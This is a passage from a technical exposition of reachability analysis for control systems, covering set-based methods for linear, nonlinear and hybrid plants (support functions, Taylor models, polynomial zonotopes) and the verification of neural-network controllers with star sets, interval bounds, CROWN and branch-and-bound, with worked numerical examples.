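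The Minkowski sum makes the sets more complicated. In the plane, adding a square with corners at (±1, ±1) to a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) gives an octagon. A program that stores vertices can compute the sum by adding each vertex of D to each vertex of MP. If P₀ has m vertices and D has q, the program stores m·q^k points after k steps. In the cruise-control example with a lead driver who may brake or coast, that is 16 × 2⁵⁰ points after 50 steps. This amounts to following every sequence of disturbances separately, which was the reason for giving up simulation.

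Many of these points lie inside the polytope and could be dropped, but Maler knows of no efficient way to find them. Even removing them would not solve the problem. Le Guernic and colleagues calculate that the set after n − 1 steps in d dimensions may have more than (2n)^(d−1)/√d true vertices. For six variables and n = 50, that is about four billion.

Facet pushing keeps the description at a fixed size. The program stores P as a set of inequalities. For each face, it finds the disturbance that pushes that face furthest outwards and moves the whole face by that amount. In the example of the square and the diamond, each side moves out by 1, which gives a square with side length 4 and area 16. This square touches the true octagon, which has area 14, on every side but has four extra corners that no trajectory reaches. According to Maler, adding redundant inequalities to cut off such corners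 can reduce the error dramatically.

Several groups worked on these methods around 2000. Pravin Varaiya applied the idea of pushing faces to the planes that touch an ellipsoid, and developed reachability methods based on ellipsoids with Alexander Kurzhanski. Maler's group in Grenoble, which included Eugene Asarin and Thao Dang, developed methods based on polytopes, as did Alongkrit Chutinan and Bruce Krogh independently. The Grenoble group bloated the convex hull by a calculated margin, while Chutinan and Krogh found the enclosing polytope for each time step by optimisation. In *Vérification et synthèse des systèmes hybrides*, a doctoral thesis that Maler supervised, Dang used Varaiya's ideas to extend the polytope method to uncertain inputs and implemented it in a program called d/dt. Althoff and colleagues count d/dt and Chutinan and Krogh's CheckMate among the first tools that could handle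 non-trivial continuous motion.

### The wrapping effect

Any method that simplifies its sets at every step adds states each time and carries them forward. The next step computes the successors of these added states as if the system could reach them, then adds more. Numerical analysts call the resulting growth the wrapping effect, and it can occur even without a disturbance.

Suppose the weight on a spring starts anywhere in a square centred on the origin, and the program stores only axis-parallel boxes. A step of π/4 seconds rotates the square by 45 degrees, and the smallest such box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long. If the program keeps only this box, the next step rotates the box by 45 degrees, and the new enclosure is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps, the true set has made a full turn and is back where it began, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times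 as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area.

Shorter steps, which reduced the error between sample times, make this error worse. A turn of one degree widens the box by only 1.7%, but a full turn now takes 360 steps, after which the box is about 480 times as wide as the original square. Althoff and colleagues state more generally that if a program simplifies its sets at every step, increasing the number of steps usually no longer reduces the error. Le Guernic and colleagues add that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

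Polytopes, ellipsoids and zonotopes can rotate with the motion, so they can represent the states of the undisturbed spring exactly. With a disturbance, however, the exact sum of ellipsoids is no longer an ellipsoid, and the exact sum of polytopes or zonotopes takes more and more vertices or generators to describe, so the program eventually has to simplify the set.

Kurzhanski and Varaiya chose each enclosing ellipsoid so that it touches the true set in one direction. If the enclosure touches the true set in direction ℓ at one step, the program makes the next enclosure touch it in direction (M⁻¹)ᵀℓ, which keeps the two in contact at every step. Le Guernic and colleagues found this much better than enclosing the set without regard to direction. But they object that nobody had reported a bound on the error in diameter or volume, and that the chosen directions may all point almost the same way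 after many steps.

### The Girard and Le Guernic scheme

Maler credits Colas Le Guernic with the observation that removed the choice between growing descriptions and growing errors. Writing out the rule Pₖ₊₁ = MPₖ ⊕ D for several steps gives

Pₖ = MᵏP₀ ⊕ Mᵏ⁻¹D ⊕ … ⊕ MD ⊕ D.

Almost all the terms of Pₖ reappear in Pₖ₊₁, so there is no need to multiply the whole of Pₖ by M again. Le Guernic and colleagues compute three sequences instead:

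Xₖ = MXₖ₋₁, starting from X₀,
Dₖ = MDₖ₋₁, starting from D₀ = D,
Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ Dₖ₋₁, starting from S₀ = {0}.

The set after k steps is then Pₖ = Xₖ ⊕ Sₖ. The matrix multiplies only Xₖ and Dₖ, whose descriptions stay the same size. Sₖ grows, but the program only adds to it.

In the one-variable system, multiplying by M halves each set, so the starting set [0, 4] becomes X₃ = [0, 0.5] after three steps. The sets D₀, D₁ and D₂ are [−1, 1], [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.25, 0.25], and their sum S₃ is [−1.75, 1.75]. Adding X₃ gives [−1.75, 2.25], the same interval as the step-by-step calculation.

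If the program stores the sets as zonotopes, the result is exact, and the running time is proportional to the number of steps and the cube of the dimension. The direct rule also gives exact zonotopes, but it multiplies a longer list of generators at every step, so its running time grows with the square of the number of steps.

The program can also simplify its results without starting the wrapping effect, because it never multiplies a simplified set. The smallest box around A ⊕ B is the sum of the smallest boxes around A and B, so the program can store Sₖ as a box and still obtain the smallest box around the true set. Suppose the spring starts from the square with corners at (±1, ±1), and a disturbance can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 in every step. After eight steps, enclosing each set in a box before computing the next gives a box that extends 19.6 from the origin in each coordinate.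 The scheme gives the smallest box, which extends 1.97.

The original version worked with zonotopes. Girard and Le Guernic, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions*, extended it in 2008 to any bounded, closed convex sets. With the rules for linear maps and Minkowski sums, the support function of Pₖ becomes

ρ_Pₖ(ℓ) = ρ_X₀((Mᵀ)ᵏℓ) + ρ_D(ℓ) + ρ_D(Mᵀℓ) + … + ρ_D((Mᵀ)ᵏ⁻¹ℓ).

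The program multiplies only the direction ℓ by Mᵀ and leaves the initial set and the disturbance set unchanged. Each step takes one matrix-vector multiplication and one evaluation of each support function. The computations for different directions are independent, so separate processors can handle them.

Many safety questions require bounding the reachable set in only one direction. The cruise-control rule is violated when p_lead − p_ego − 1.4·v_ego falls below 10. For a linear version of the loop, the program would compute the largest value of p_ego + 1.4·v_ego − p_lead over the six-dimensional reachable set at each step. If this value never exceeds −10, the cars keep the required distance at every sample time.

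The same calculation can produce a trajectory that reaches the bound. Girard and Le Guernic record which point of X₀ and which point of D attains the maximum in each term of the formula. The worst possible trajectory starts at the recorded point of X₀ and takes the recorded points of D, in reverse order, as its disturbances. In the one-variable example, the largest value after three steps is 2.25. The recorded points are a starting state of 4 and a disturbance of 1 in every step, so the trajectory goes from 4 to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25. For linear systems, this largely answers Maler's complaint that set-based programs don't give engineers a trajectory to examine.

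In continuous time, the program also has to cover the disturbance's effect between samples. For a step of length r and a disturbance w(t) that stays in V, Le Guernic and Girard take D to be rV enlarged by a ball whose radius comes from the same remainder of the exponential series. They prove that the distance between the computed and true sets shrinks at least in proportion to r. The constant in their bound contains the factor e^(T‖A‖), so the guarantee weakens quickly as the time horizon T grows. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error may be much smaller.

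The scheme depends on multiplying by the same matrix at every step. Girard and Le Guernic acknowledge that it does not extend to linear systems whose matrix changes over time. Varaiya's earlier method could handle those systems. A neural-network controller creates a harder version of this problem, because how strongly its command responds to the state can differ between states in the same set.

### Dimensions and run times

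Le Guernic and colleagues tested the zonotope version over 100 steps. The computation took 0.11 seconds for a system with 20 variables, 8.4 seconds for 100 variables, and 136 seconds for 200. Storing boxes instead of exact zonotopes hardly changed the time but reduced the memory for 200 variables from 133 to 3.7 megabytes. Maler's tutorial gives a faster time for the first prototype, 1,000 steps with 200 variables within two minutes, but does not explain the difference.

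Girard and Le Guernic compared the support-function version with this earlier algorithm on randomly generated systems, again over 100 steps. They used a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 and stopped the programs after 90 seconds. The times below, in seconds, are for initial and disturbance sets stored as zonotopes.

| Variables | Earlier algorithm, one direction | Support functions, one direction | Earlier algorithm, one direction per variable | Support functions, one direction per variable |
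|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.86 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 5.44 | 0.05 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 85.9 | 0.28 | over 90 | over 90 |

Support functions were about 300 times faster for a single direction and 500 variables. The advantage almost disappeared when the program needed as many directions as variables. Support functions are therefore most useful when the unsafe set depends on one or a few quantities.

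They also analysed an electrical transmission line, modelled as a long chain of components with 81 variables for the voltages and currents. They checked whether the voltage at the receiving end would overshoot or settle too slowly after a switch at the sending end. The program bounded this voltage over 3 nanoseconds of circuit time in 0.10 seconds.

*Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, handles uncertain coefficients by allowing each entry of the matrix A to lie anywhere in an interval. The method still computes zonotopes for systems with up to 100 variables within a few seconds.

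Althoff and colleagues report in their survey that these methods are usually insufficient beyond about 1,000 variables. One way to handle larger systems is to divide the variables into small groups and store a separate low-dimensional set for each group. In *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices*, Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018) used this approach on a continuous-time system with more than 10,000 variables, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. They describe the losses in accuracy as modest. However, separate sets cannot record how variables in different groups depend on each other. If the two cars' positions were in different groups, for example, the program would have to assume that any possible position of one car could occur with any possible position of the other. Largely the same researchers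 (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2022) later wrote that the available algorithms for such systems still lacked scalability.

The support-function scheme became the main verification procedure of SpaceEx, a tool that Goran Frehse's team developed for linear systems that can also switch between modes. Maler says it can handle quite large systems. He adds that building SpaceEx confirmed how much work it takes to turn a good idea into a tool that reliably handles large, practical systems, even though the linear problem might seem solved.

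## Nonlinear and mode-switching plants

The methods for linear systems rely on the fact that a matrix maps the convex hull of a set of points to the convex hull of their images. Maler points out that nonlinear functions lack this property. Suppose a car drives from the origin at 1 metre per second for one second, with an unknown heading ψ between −60° and 60°. Its position obeys x′ = cos ψ and y′ = sin ψ. The two extreme headings take it to (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and the convex hull of these points is a line segment. A car that drives straight ahead ends at (1, 0), half a metre outside it. The possible end positions form an arc, and even the convex hull of the arc consists almost entirely of points where the car can't be after one second.

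Nonlinear plants also lack superposition, as Althoff and colleagues note. The effect of a disturbance depends on the plant's state when it occurs. Girard and Le Guernic's scheme relies on superposition, because it computes the effects of the starting state and the disturbance separately and adds them.

### Hybridization

One remedy is to replace the nonlinear plant with many linear ones. The program cuts the state space into cells, usually cubes. For each cell s it computes a matrix A_s and an error polytope V_s such that

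f(x) − A_s x lies in V_s for every x in s.

Inside the cell, the program analyses the linear system x′ = A_s x + v, where the disturbance v can take any value in V_s. Every trajectory of the original plant is also a trajectory of this approximation, so a proof that the approximation is safe also holds for the plant. When the computed set reaches the edge of the cell, the program intersects it with the boundary and continues with the matrix and error polytope of the next cell. This method is called hybridization because it turns a smooth plant into one that switches between modes.

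For the equation x′ = x² on the cell from 1 to 1.5, the line 2.5x − 1.5 meets the parabola x² at both ends of the cell and lies above it in between, by at most 0.0625. The program can replace x² with the line plus an error between −0.0625 and 0. Halving the cell's width divides the error by four. An older method stored only a constant range of speeds for each cell, here 1 to 2.25, which is 20 times as wide as the error around the line.

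A still cruder approach records only which neighbouring cells the plant can enter from each cell. If one trajectory crosses from cell 1 to cell 2 and another from cell 2 to cell 3, the model allows the plant to go from 1 to 3, even if no trajectory does. Maler calls this false transitivity and says it often leaves such models with too many spurious behaviours to be useful. Hybridization reduces the problem by tracking where in the cell the states lie.

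A fixed grid scales poorly with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, the six-variable cruise-control problem has a million cells. A program can avoid creating most of them by adding each cell only when the computed set reaches it, but in six dimensions a set near a corner can enter up to 64 cells at once. Each piece of the set then needs its own computation and can split again at the next boundary. Maler considers the method impractical beyond three dimensions.

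Thao Dang and colleagues developed a dynamic version without a grid. The program draws a region around the current set, linearises f there, and applies the linear method until the set leaves the region. It then undoes the last step, which the error bound did not cover, and draws a new region around the set. Successive regions overlap, so the program never has to cut the set at a boundary.

Finding a new linear approximation and bounding its error takes a lot of computation. Larger regions reduce how often this is needed, but they have larger errors. Some researchers make the region long in directions where f has little curvature. Others compute a new approximation for every time interval. If the error becomes too large, the program can split the set and treat the parts separately, which requires more computation.

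### Hybrid automata

Some plants switch modes by themselves. A braking car obeys v′ = −2 until it stops, and then v′ = 0. Without the second mode, the modeled car would stop and then accelerate backwards. Gear changes and thermostats are other common examples.

A hybrid automaton describes such a plant. It has finitely many modes, each with its own differential equation and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the plant stays in that mode. Each transition between modes has a guard, the set of states in which the switch can happen, and may have a reset, which changes the state instantly. For the braking car, the invariant is v ≥ 0, the guard is v = 0, and there is no reset. A bouncing ball needs a reset that reverses its velocity.

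Random simulation can easily miss a mode. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan run 5,000 simulations, from random starting states, of an automaton with four modes and three continuous variables. One of the modes appears in only six of the trajectories. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

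A reachability program handles a mode switch as follows:

1. It computes the reachable sets in the current mode and discards states that violate the invariant.
2. It intersects each of these sets with the guard.
3. It applies the reset to the intersections.
4. It merges the resulting pieces, if there are many, and uses the merged set as the initial set in the new mode.

Most reachability programs assume that the plant may switch modes anywhere in the guard or stay in the old mode while the invariant holds. Most simulators force the switch as soon as it becomes possible. Althoff and colleagues point out this difference, which can make the two kinds of program give different behaviours for the same model.

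One of the three complications Maler lists is that intersection destroys the efficient representation of linear reachable sets. The sum that Girard and Le Guernic's scheme accumulates must be intersected with an invariant or guard, and the new mode has a different matrix. The program must then enclose the set in a simpler shape, so the wrapping effect returns.

The set also usually takes many time steps to cross the guard. Suppose a lead car travelling at 30 to 32 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops after 15 to 16 seconds, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, at least ten consecutive sets overlap the guard. If each overlap started its own computation, and each computation met two more such guards, there would be at least a thousand computations.

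Merging the pieces avoids this growth but adds states that the system cannot reach. If a second car in the same example follows at a steady 20 metres per second, the lead car has travelled 225 to 256 metres by the time it stops, and the follower 300 to 320. A box around all the pieces includes the combination of the lead car's shortest distance and the follower's longest, so the gap appears to shrink by up to 95 metres. It actually shrinks by at most 75, because when the lead car stops after only 225 metres, the follower has covered only 300. A convex hull would preserve the link between the two distances but usually takes more work to compute. Althoff and colleagues warn that repeated merging can make the error explode.

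Even if every crossing is clean, the program has to follow each transition when several leave a mode. With two possible transitions at every switch, ten switches produce 1,024 sequences of modes.

### Taylor-model integration

Linearisation approximates the plant's equation. A method that Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed approximates the solution instead, as a polynomial in the starting state z and the time t. A Taylor model consists of such a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that

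x(t) − p(z, t) lies in I

for every starting state in the set and every time in the step. Xin Chen's program Flow\* uses this method, as do Ariadne and JuliaReach. Because the polynomial can bend, the enclosure can follow a curved set such as the car's arc.

The method starts by rewriting x′ = f(x) with x(0) = z as an integral equation:

x(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The right-hand side defines the Picard operator. Given any candidate function, it integrates f along that candidate and returns a new function. The true solution is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, set out how a program in the style of Flow\* uses the operator for one time step:

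1. Apply the operator repeatedly to a first guess, cutting off terms above a chosen degree. The result is the polynomial p.
2. Guess a remainder I.
3. Apply the operator to p + I, using interval arithmetic to cover every function within the band, and subtract p. The result is a new interval I′.
4. If I′ lies inside I, the remainder is valid, and repeating the third step can tighten it. If not, enlarge I and try again.

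The enclosure at the end of each step is the starting set for the next. The resulting chain of enclosures is called a flowpipe.

Schauder's fixed-point theorem justifies the test in the fourth step. If the operator maps the band of functions around p into itself, the band must contain a function that the operator leaves unchanged, and the only such function is the solution.

Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the equation x′ = x² with starting states from 1 to 1.25 and a step of 1/8. Applying the operator once to the constant z gives the polynomial r = z + z²t. They guess a remainder between −1/8 and 1/8. If e is the unknown error, then

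(r + e)² = r² + 2re + e².

During the step, r stays between 1 and 1.5, so 2re lies between −0.375 and 0.375, and e² is at most 0.016. The integral of these two terms over the step lies between −0.047 and 0.049. Integrating r² gives the polynomial plus two extra terms, z³t² + z⁴t³/3, which add at most 0.033. The new interval is therefore [−0.047, 0.082], which lies inside the guess, so the enclosure is valid.

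Repeating the calculation with the new interval shrinks it towards [0, 0.05]. The program proves this bound without using an exact solution, but this equation has one, x = z/(1 − zt). It exceeds the polynomial by at most 0.036, so the bound is the right size.

The same calculation shows when the test fails. Let h be the time step, m the largest value of the missing terms, and r now the largest value of the polynomial. A remainder from 0 to u passes only if

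m + 2rhu + hu² ≤ u.

The guess has to cover the missing terms and the growth of its own error during the step. With the same polynomial, this condition gives the following results for other steps and starting sets.

| Starting states | Time step | Smallest remainder that passes | Largest true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 1/16 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 1/4 | none | 0.18 |
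| 1 to 2 | 1/8 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 1 to 2.25 | 1/8 | none | 0.25 |

A longer step increases both m, roughly with the square of h, and the factor 2rh that multiplies the guess. A larger starting set has a similar effect because one remainder must cover every state in the set, including the worst, and the solution curves most sharply when x is large. If the step or the set is too large, enlarging the guess always produces an even larger result, so the program has to shorten the step, split the set or use a polynomial of higher degree.

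The width of the set also matters, because programs limit the degree in z as well as in t. If a program drops the squared term in a state's distance from the centre of the set, the remainder has to include it. Doubling the set's width makes that term four times as large.

The number of terms in a polynomial grows quickly with its degree and number of variables. With six state variables and time, a polynomial of degree four can have 330 terms for each state variable, and with twelve state variables it can have 2,380. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) explains that Ariadne keeps its polynomials short by moving terms with small coefficients into the remainder. Shen and Chou allow only linear terms and a few quadratic ones, which lets a graphics processor compute many reachable sets in parallel but somewhat reduces accuracy on strongly curved sets.

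The remainder is a box, and passing it from step to step causes the wrapping effect. Flow\* and Ariadne reduce this effect by preconditioning. They store each enclosure as two Taylor models, one that converts the starting states into coordinates suited to the current set and one that describes the motion in those coordinates. A program has to combine the two before it can compare the enclosure accurately with an unsafe set, and *Technical Report* (2020), on checking timed requirements with Flow\*, reports that this takes a lot of computation.

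Flow\* also handles mode switches. To intersect an enclosure with a guard, it narrows the ranges of starting states and times to those that could satisfy the guard, and the result is still a Taylor model. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe its use on an automated insulin pump, where a nonlinear model of the patient is combined with a controller that switches between dosage levels. Flow\* proved that blood glucose would stay below 260 milligrams per decilitre for 24 hours with one version of the controller, but could not prove this for another version.

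All these guarantees assume that the program carries out the test correctly. Qian and Platzer built an independent checker and gave it 17 flowpipes for benchmarks from the yearly competition. It certified all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach, in eight cases because the first step failed the test. A rejected enclosure may still contain all the reachable states, since the test is sufficient but not necessary. However, the rejections led Qian and Platzer to programming errors in two tools. They could exploit these errors to produce incorrect enclosures on other problems. Checking each certified flowpipe took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes.

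### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from Matthias Althoff's group, can also work with curved sets. A polynomial zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope by allowing powers and products of the coefficients αᵢ:

c + α₁g₁ + α₁²g₂ + α₁α₂g₃ + …

For the car with the unknown heading, the points (1, 0) + α(0, 0.87) + α²(−0.5, 0) form a curve that passes through both ends and the middle of the true arc and stays within about 3 centimetres of it. Adding a small box makes this an over-approximation. An ordinary zonotope would fill in a whole rectangle because it has to treat α and α² as unrelated.

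This method approximates the equation, unlike Taylor-model integration. At each time step, the program expands f around a point in or near the current set into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and a remainder. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the remainder over all the states the plant may visit during the step. It propagates the linear part with the matrix exponential, as for a linear plant. Squaring and multiplying the variables of a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope, so the program can also apply the quadratic part without changing the set representation. It then adds the remainder as a disturbance.

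The equation x′ = x² illustrates the benefit of keeping the quadratic part. From starting states between 1 and 1.25, the plant reaches at most 1.48 within a time step of 1/8. A linear approximation around the middle of the range from 1 to 1.48 has an error of up to 0.058. Doubling the step raises this bound to 0.17, and widening the starting states to between 1 and 2 with the original step raises it to 0.69. Keeping the quadratic part removes this error, because x² has no higher-order terms. The program must still bound the error from converting differential equations into difference equations, which it has to do because polynomial differential equations generally have no exact solution formula.

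Althoff and colleagues state that Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can express the same sets but make different operations convenient. Adding two polynomial zonotopes takes little more than joining their lists of generators, while adding Taylor models requires renaming their variables. The time needed to compute a quadratic map grows with the fourth power of the number of variables. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduced a more compact form that stores only the products that occur. Intersecting a polynomial zonotope with a guard remains difficult because the result is usually not a polynomial zonotope. A later extension adds constraints on the coefficients and can represent such intersections exactly.

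In 2014 Maler thought it too early to predict which nonlinear methods would survive. Both of these did, but using them still takes expertise. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that Flow\*'s running time and error vary vastly with the choice of time step, polynomial degree and merging strategy. They say set-based methods can handle tens of variables for nonlinear plants, hundreds for linear plants that switch modes, and more than a billion for some purely linear plants. Plants made of loosely connected parts can be larger, because a program can analyse the parts separately.

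For a plant with a digital controller, these programs treat the command as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero until the next reading. They can then compute the plant's motion over one control period if they are given the set of commands the controller may issue at the start of that period.

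## Propagating a set through a neural network

The set of commands contains every output the network can produce from the readings the controller may receive. Zonotopes and several other set representations handle the linear part of each layer, z = Wy + b, exactly. The activation function is nonlinear, so the set's exact image under it is often not convex.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons already has this problem:

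F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network computes the absolute value of x, so for x between −1 and 1 the output ranges over [0, 1]. Plotted in the plane, the outputs of the two hidden neurons trace an L-shape from (0, 1) down to the origin and across to (1, 0).

### Exact propagation with star sets

A ReLU is linear wherever its input z keeps the same sign. A neuron is stable if z keeps the same sign over the whole input set. If z changes sign within the set, the neuron is unstable, and an exact algorithm has to split the set along z = 0 and propagate both parts.

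Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, store the parts as star sets. A star contains all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where the coefficients satisfy Cα ≤ d.

The centre c and the vectors vᵢ work as in a zonotope, but the coefficients may obey any list of linear inequalities, so a star can represent any polytope. The linear part of a layer replaces c with Wc + b and each vᵢ with Wvᵢ, and leaves the inequalities alone. Cutting a star with a half-space h·x ≤ g adds one inequality,

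(h·v₁)α₁ + … + (h·v_m)α_m ≤ g − h·c,

and leaves the centre and the vectors alone. Stars therefore handle both steps cheaply, which neither zonotopes nor polytopes stored as inequalities do.

For each layer, the program works as follows:

1. Apply the weights and biases to the star.
2. For each neuron, solve linear programs to find the smallest and largest value of z.
3. If the neuron is stable, keep its coordinate or set it to zero.
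4. If it is unstable, cut the star in two, and set the coordinate to zero in the part where z < 0.

In the two-neuron example, the input star has centre 0, the single vector 1, and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The weights map it to the points (α, −α). Applying ReLU(x) splits this set into (α, −α) for α ≥ 0 and (0, −α) for α < 0. The input to ReLU(−x) has a fixed sign in each part, so applying it requires no further split and gives (α, 0) and (0, −α). Adding the coordinates gives [0, 1].

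Every piece still uses the coefficients of the input star, so the program can trace each output back to the inputs that produce it. If a piece contains a forbidden output, its inequalities describe exactly the inputs responsible. NNV, the MATLAB toolbox in which Tran and colleagues implemented the method, can use this to construct the complete set of counterexamples. The shared coefficients matter even more when the network is part of a control loop.

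The number of pieces is a problem because n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a solver may have to check all of them in the worst case. Each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Most combinations are usually impossible. In the example, only two of the four occur. One layer of 20 neurons with five inputs, as in the cruise-control network, makes at most 20 flat cuts through the five-dimensional input space. These can divide it into at most 21,700 pieces, far fewer than 2²⁰, but the next layer can cut each of those pieces again.

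Depth alone can produce exponential growth, even with a single input. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into another copy of T gives two such peaks, and a third copy gives four. Twenty copies use only 40 neurons, of which 20 are unstable, and their graph has more than a million straight pieces.

### What NP-completeness implies

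A better exact method would probably not avoid this growth in general. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* reports that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result it takes from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver of that name. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given set leads to an output that satisfies given linear inequalities, such as "the commanded acceleration is above 2". It is in NP because anyone given such an input can check it quickly, and it is complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

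Boolean satisfiability can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a list true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, the network also computes the term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes all the clause neurons and all these terms zero.

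So a method that verified every ReLU network in time polynomial in its size would solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether a particular network is hard. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each. Unlike the safety of a loop over unlimited time, the verification of a ReLU network is decidable, so an exact method always finishes given enough time and memory.

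### Interval bounds

If exact propagation takes too long, a program can over-approximate. The cheapest way is to store only a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. Write W⁺ for the positive entries of the weight matrix and W⁻ for the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ z ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The ReLU turns the interval [l, u] for each entry of z into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and the program moves on to the next layer. Propagating intervals through the whole network takes about as long as evaluating it a few times. Everett places interval bound propagation at the fast and conservative extreme of the available methods.

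In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLUs lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2], but the true maximum is 1. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals don't include the information that both neurons depend on the same x. This error, called dependency loss, occurs when quantities that vary together are bounded as if they varied independently.

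The error can grow quickly with depth. The width of the interval for z is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In a layer of 20 neurons whose weights are all 0.3 or −0.3, the width grows by a factor of 6. Five such layers could multiply the width by 7,776, even if positive and negative contributions largely cancel in the real network.

### Linear bounds and zonotopes

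Methods that keep track of the input lose less. Suppose l < 0 < u, so the neuron is unstable. Its ReLU lies between two straight lines:

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope s between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the function.

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, combines these lines into bounds on the whole network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how this works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound:

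1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute z = Wy + b and collect terms, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLUs.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, so that F(x) ≤ a·x + e.
5. Set each input to the top of its range if its coefficient in a is positive, and to the bottom if it is negative.

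Contributions that depend on the same input can cancel in the third step. For the two-neuron network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. They add up to 1 because the terms in x cancel. The lower lines add up to s₁x − s₂x, which is 0 if the slopes are equal. The computed range is then [0, 1], which is exact.

The choice of slopes affects how tight the bound is. With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, the lower bound is x, which can be as low as −1. α-CROWN, an improved version of the method, optimizes the slopes to make the bound as tight as possible, much as training optimizes a network's weights.

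Computing the lines also requires l and u for every hidden neuron. Li and colleagues say that running the same procedure on the part of the network that ends at each neuron gives the tightest bounds. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can run many passes in parallel.

A zonotope moves forwards through the network instead. At an unstable neuron, the program replaces ReLU(z) with

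λz + μ + μα, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and α is a new coefficient between −1 and 1.

This describes a band with parallel sides that contains the ReLU's graph. With x = α₁, the two neurons of the example become α₁/2 + 1/4 + α₂/4 and −α₁/2 + 1/4 + α₃/4. The α₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/2 + α₂/4 + α₃/4, which again ranges over [0, 1]. Each unstable neuron adds a generator, so the description grows with the number of unstable neurons, but without splitting the set. The competition entries CORA and PyRAT rely on zonotopes.

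These methods aren't always exact. Take a controller whose command rises with x and levels off at 0.5:

G(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1.

| Method | Range for F | Range for G |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−0.5, 1] |
| Zonotope | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.875] |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | [0, 1] | [−0.25, 0.75] |

Linear bounds do better than the zonotope on G because the slope of their lower line can be chosen, while the zonotope's band must have parallel sides. On the chain of tents, linear bounds with the right slopes give the exact range [0, 1] for any number of copies, so the range of a function with a million pieces isn't necessarily hard to find.

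Sigmoid and tanh networks have no linear pieces, so cutting the set never makes them exactly linear, but the same procedure works once the program has a line above and a line below each curve. For positive z, tanh bends downwards, so the line joining two points on the curve is a lower bound between them, and a tangent is an upper bound. For negative z the roles are reversed, and if the interval of inputs contains zero, the program can use a suitable tangent on each side. Smaller input sets help here too, because the largest gap between the curve and the lower line falls from about 0.08 on the interval from 0 to 1 to 0.014 on the interval from 0 to 0.5.

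### Branch-and-bound

Suppose the command G must never exceed 0.6. The linear bound of 0.75 can't prove this. Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases, computes new bounds for each, and splits again only where the bounds are still too loose.

Here one split at x = 0 is enough. If x is negative, both neurons output zero and G = 0. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is simply x, and a lower line of slope 1 for ReLU(x − 0.5) gives

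G ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

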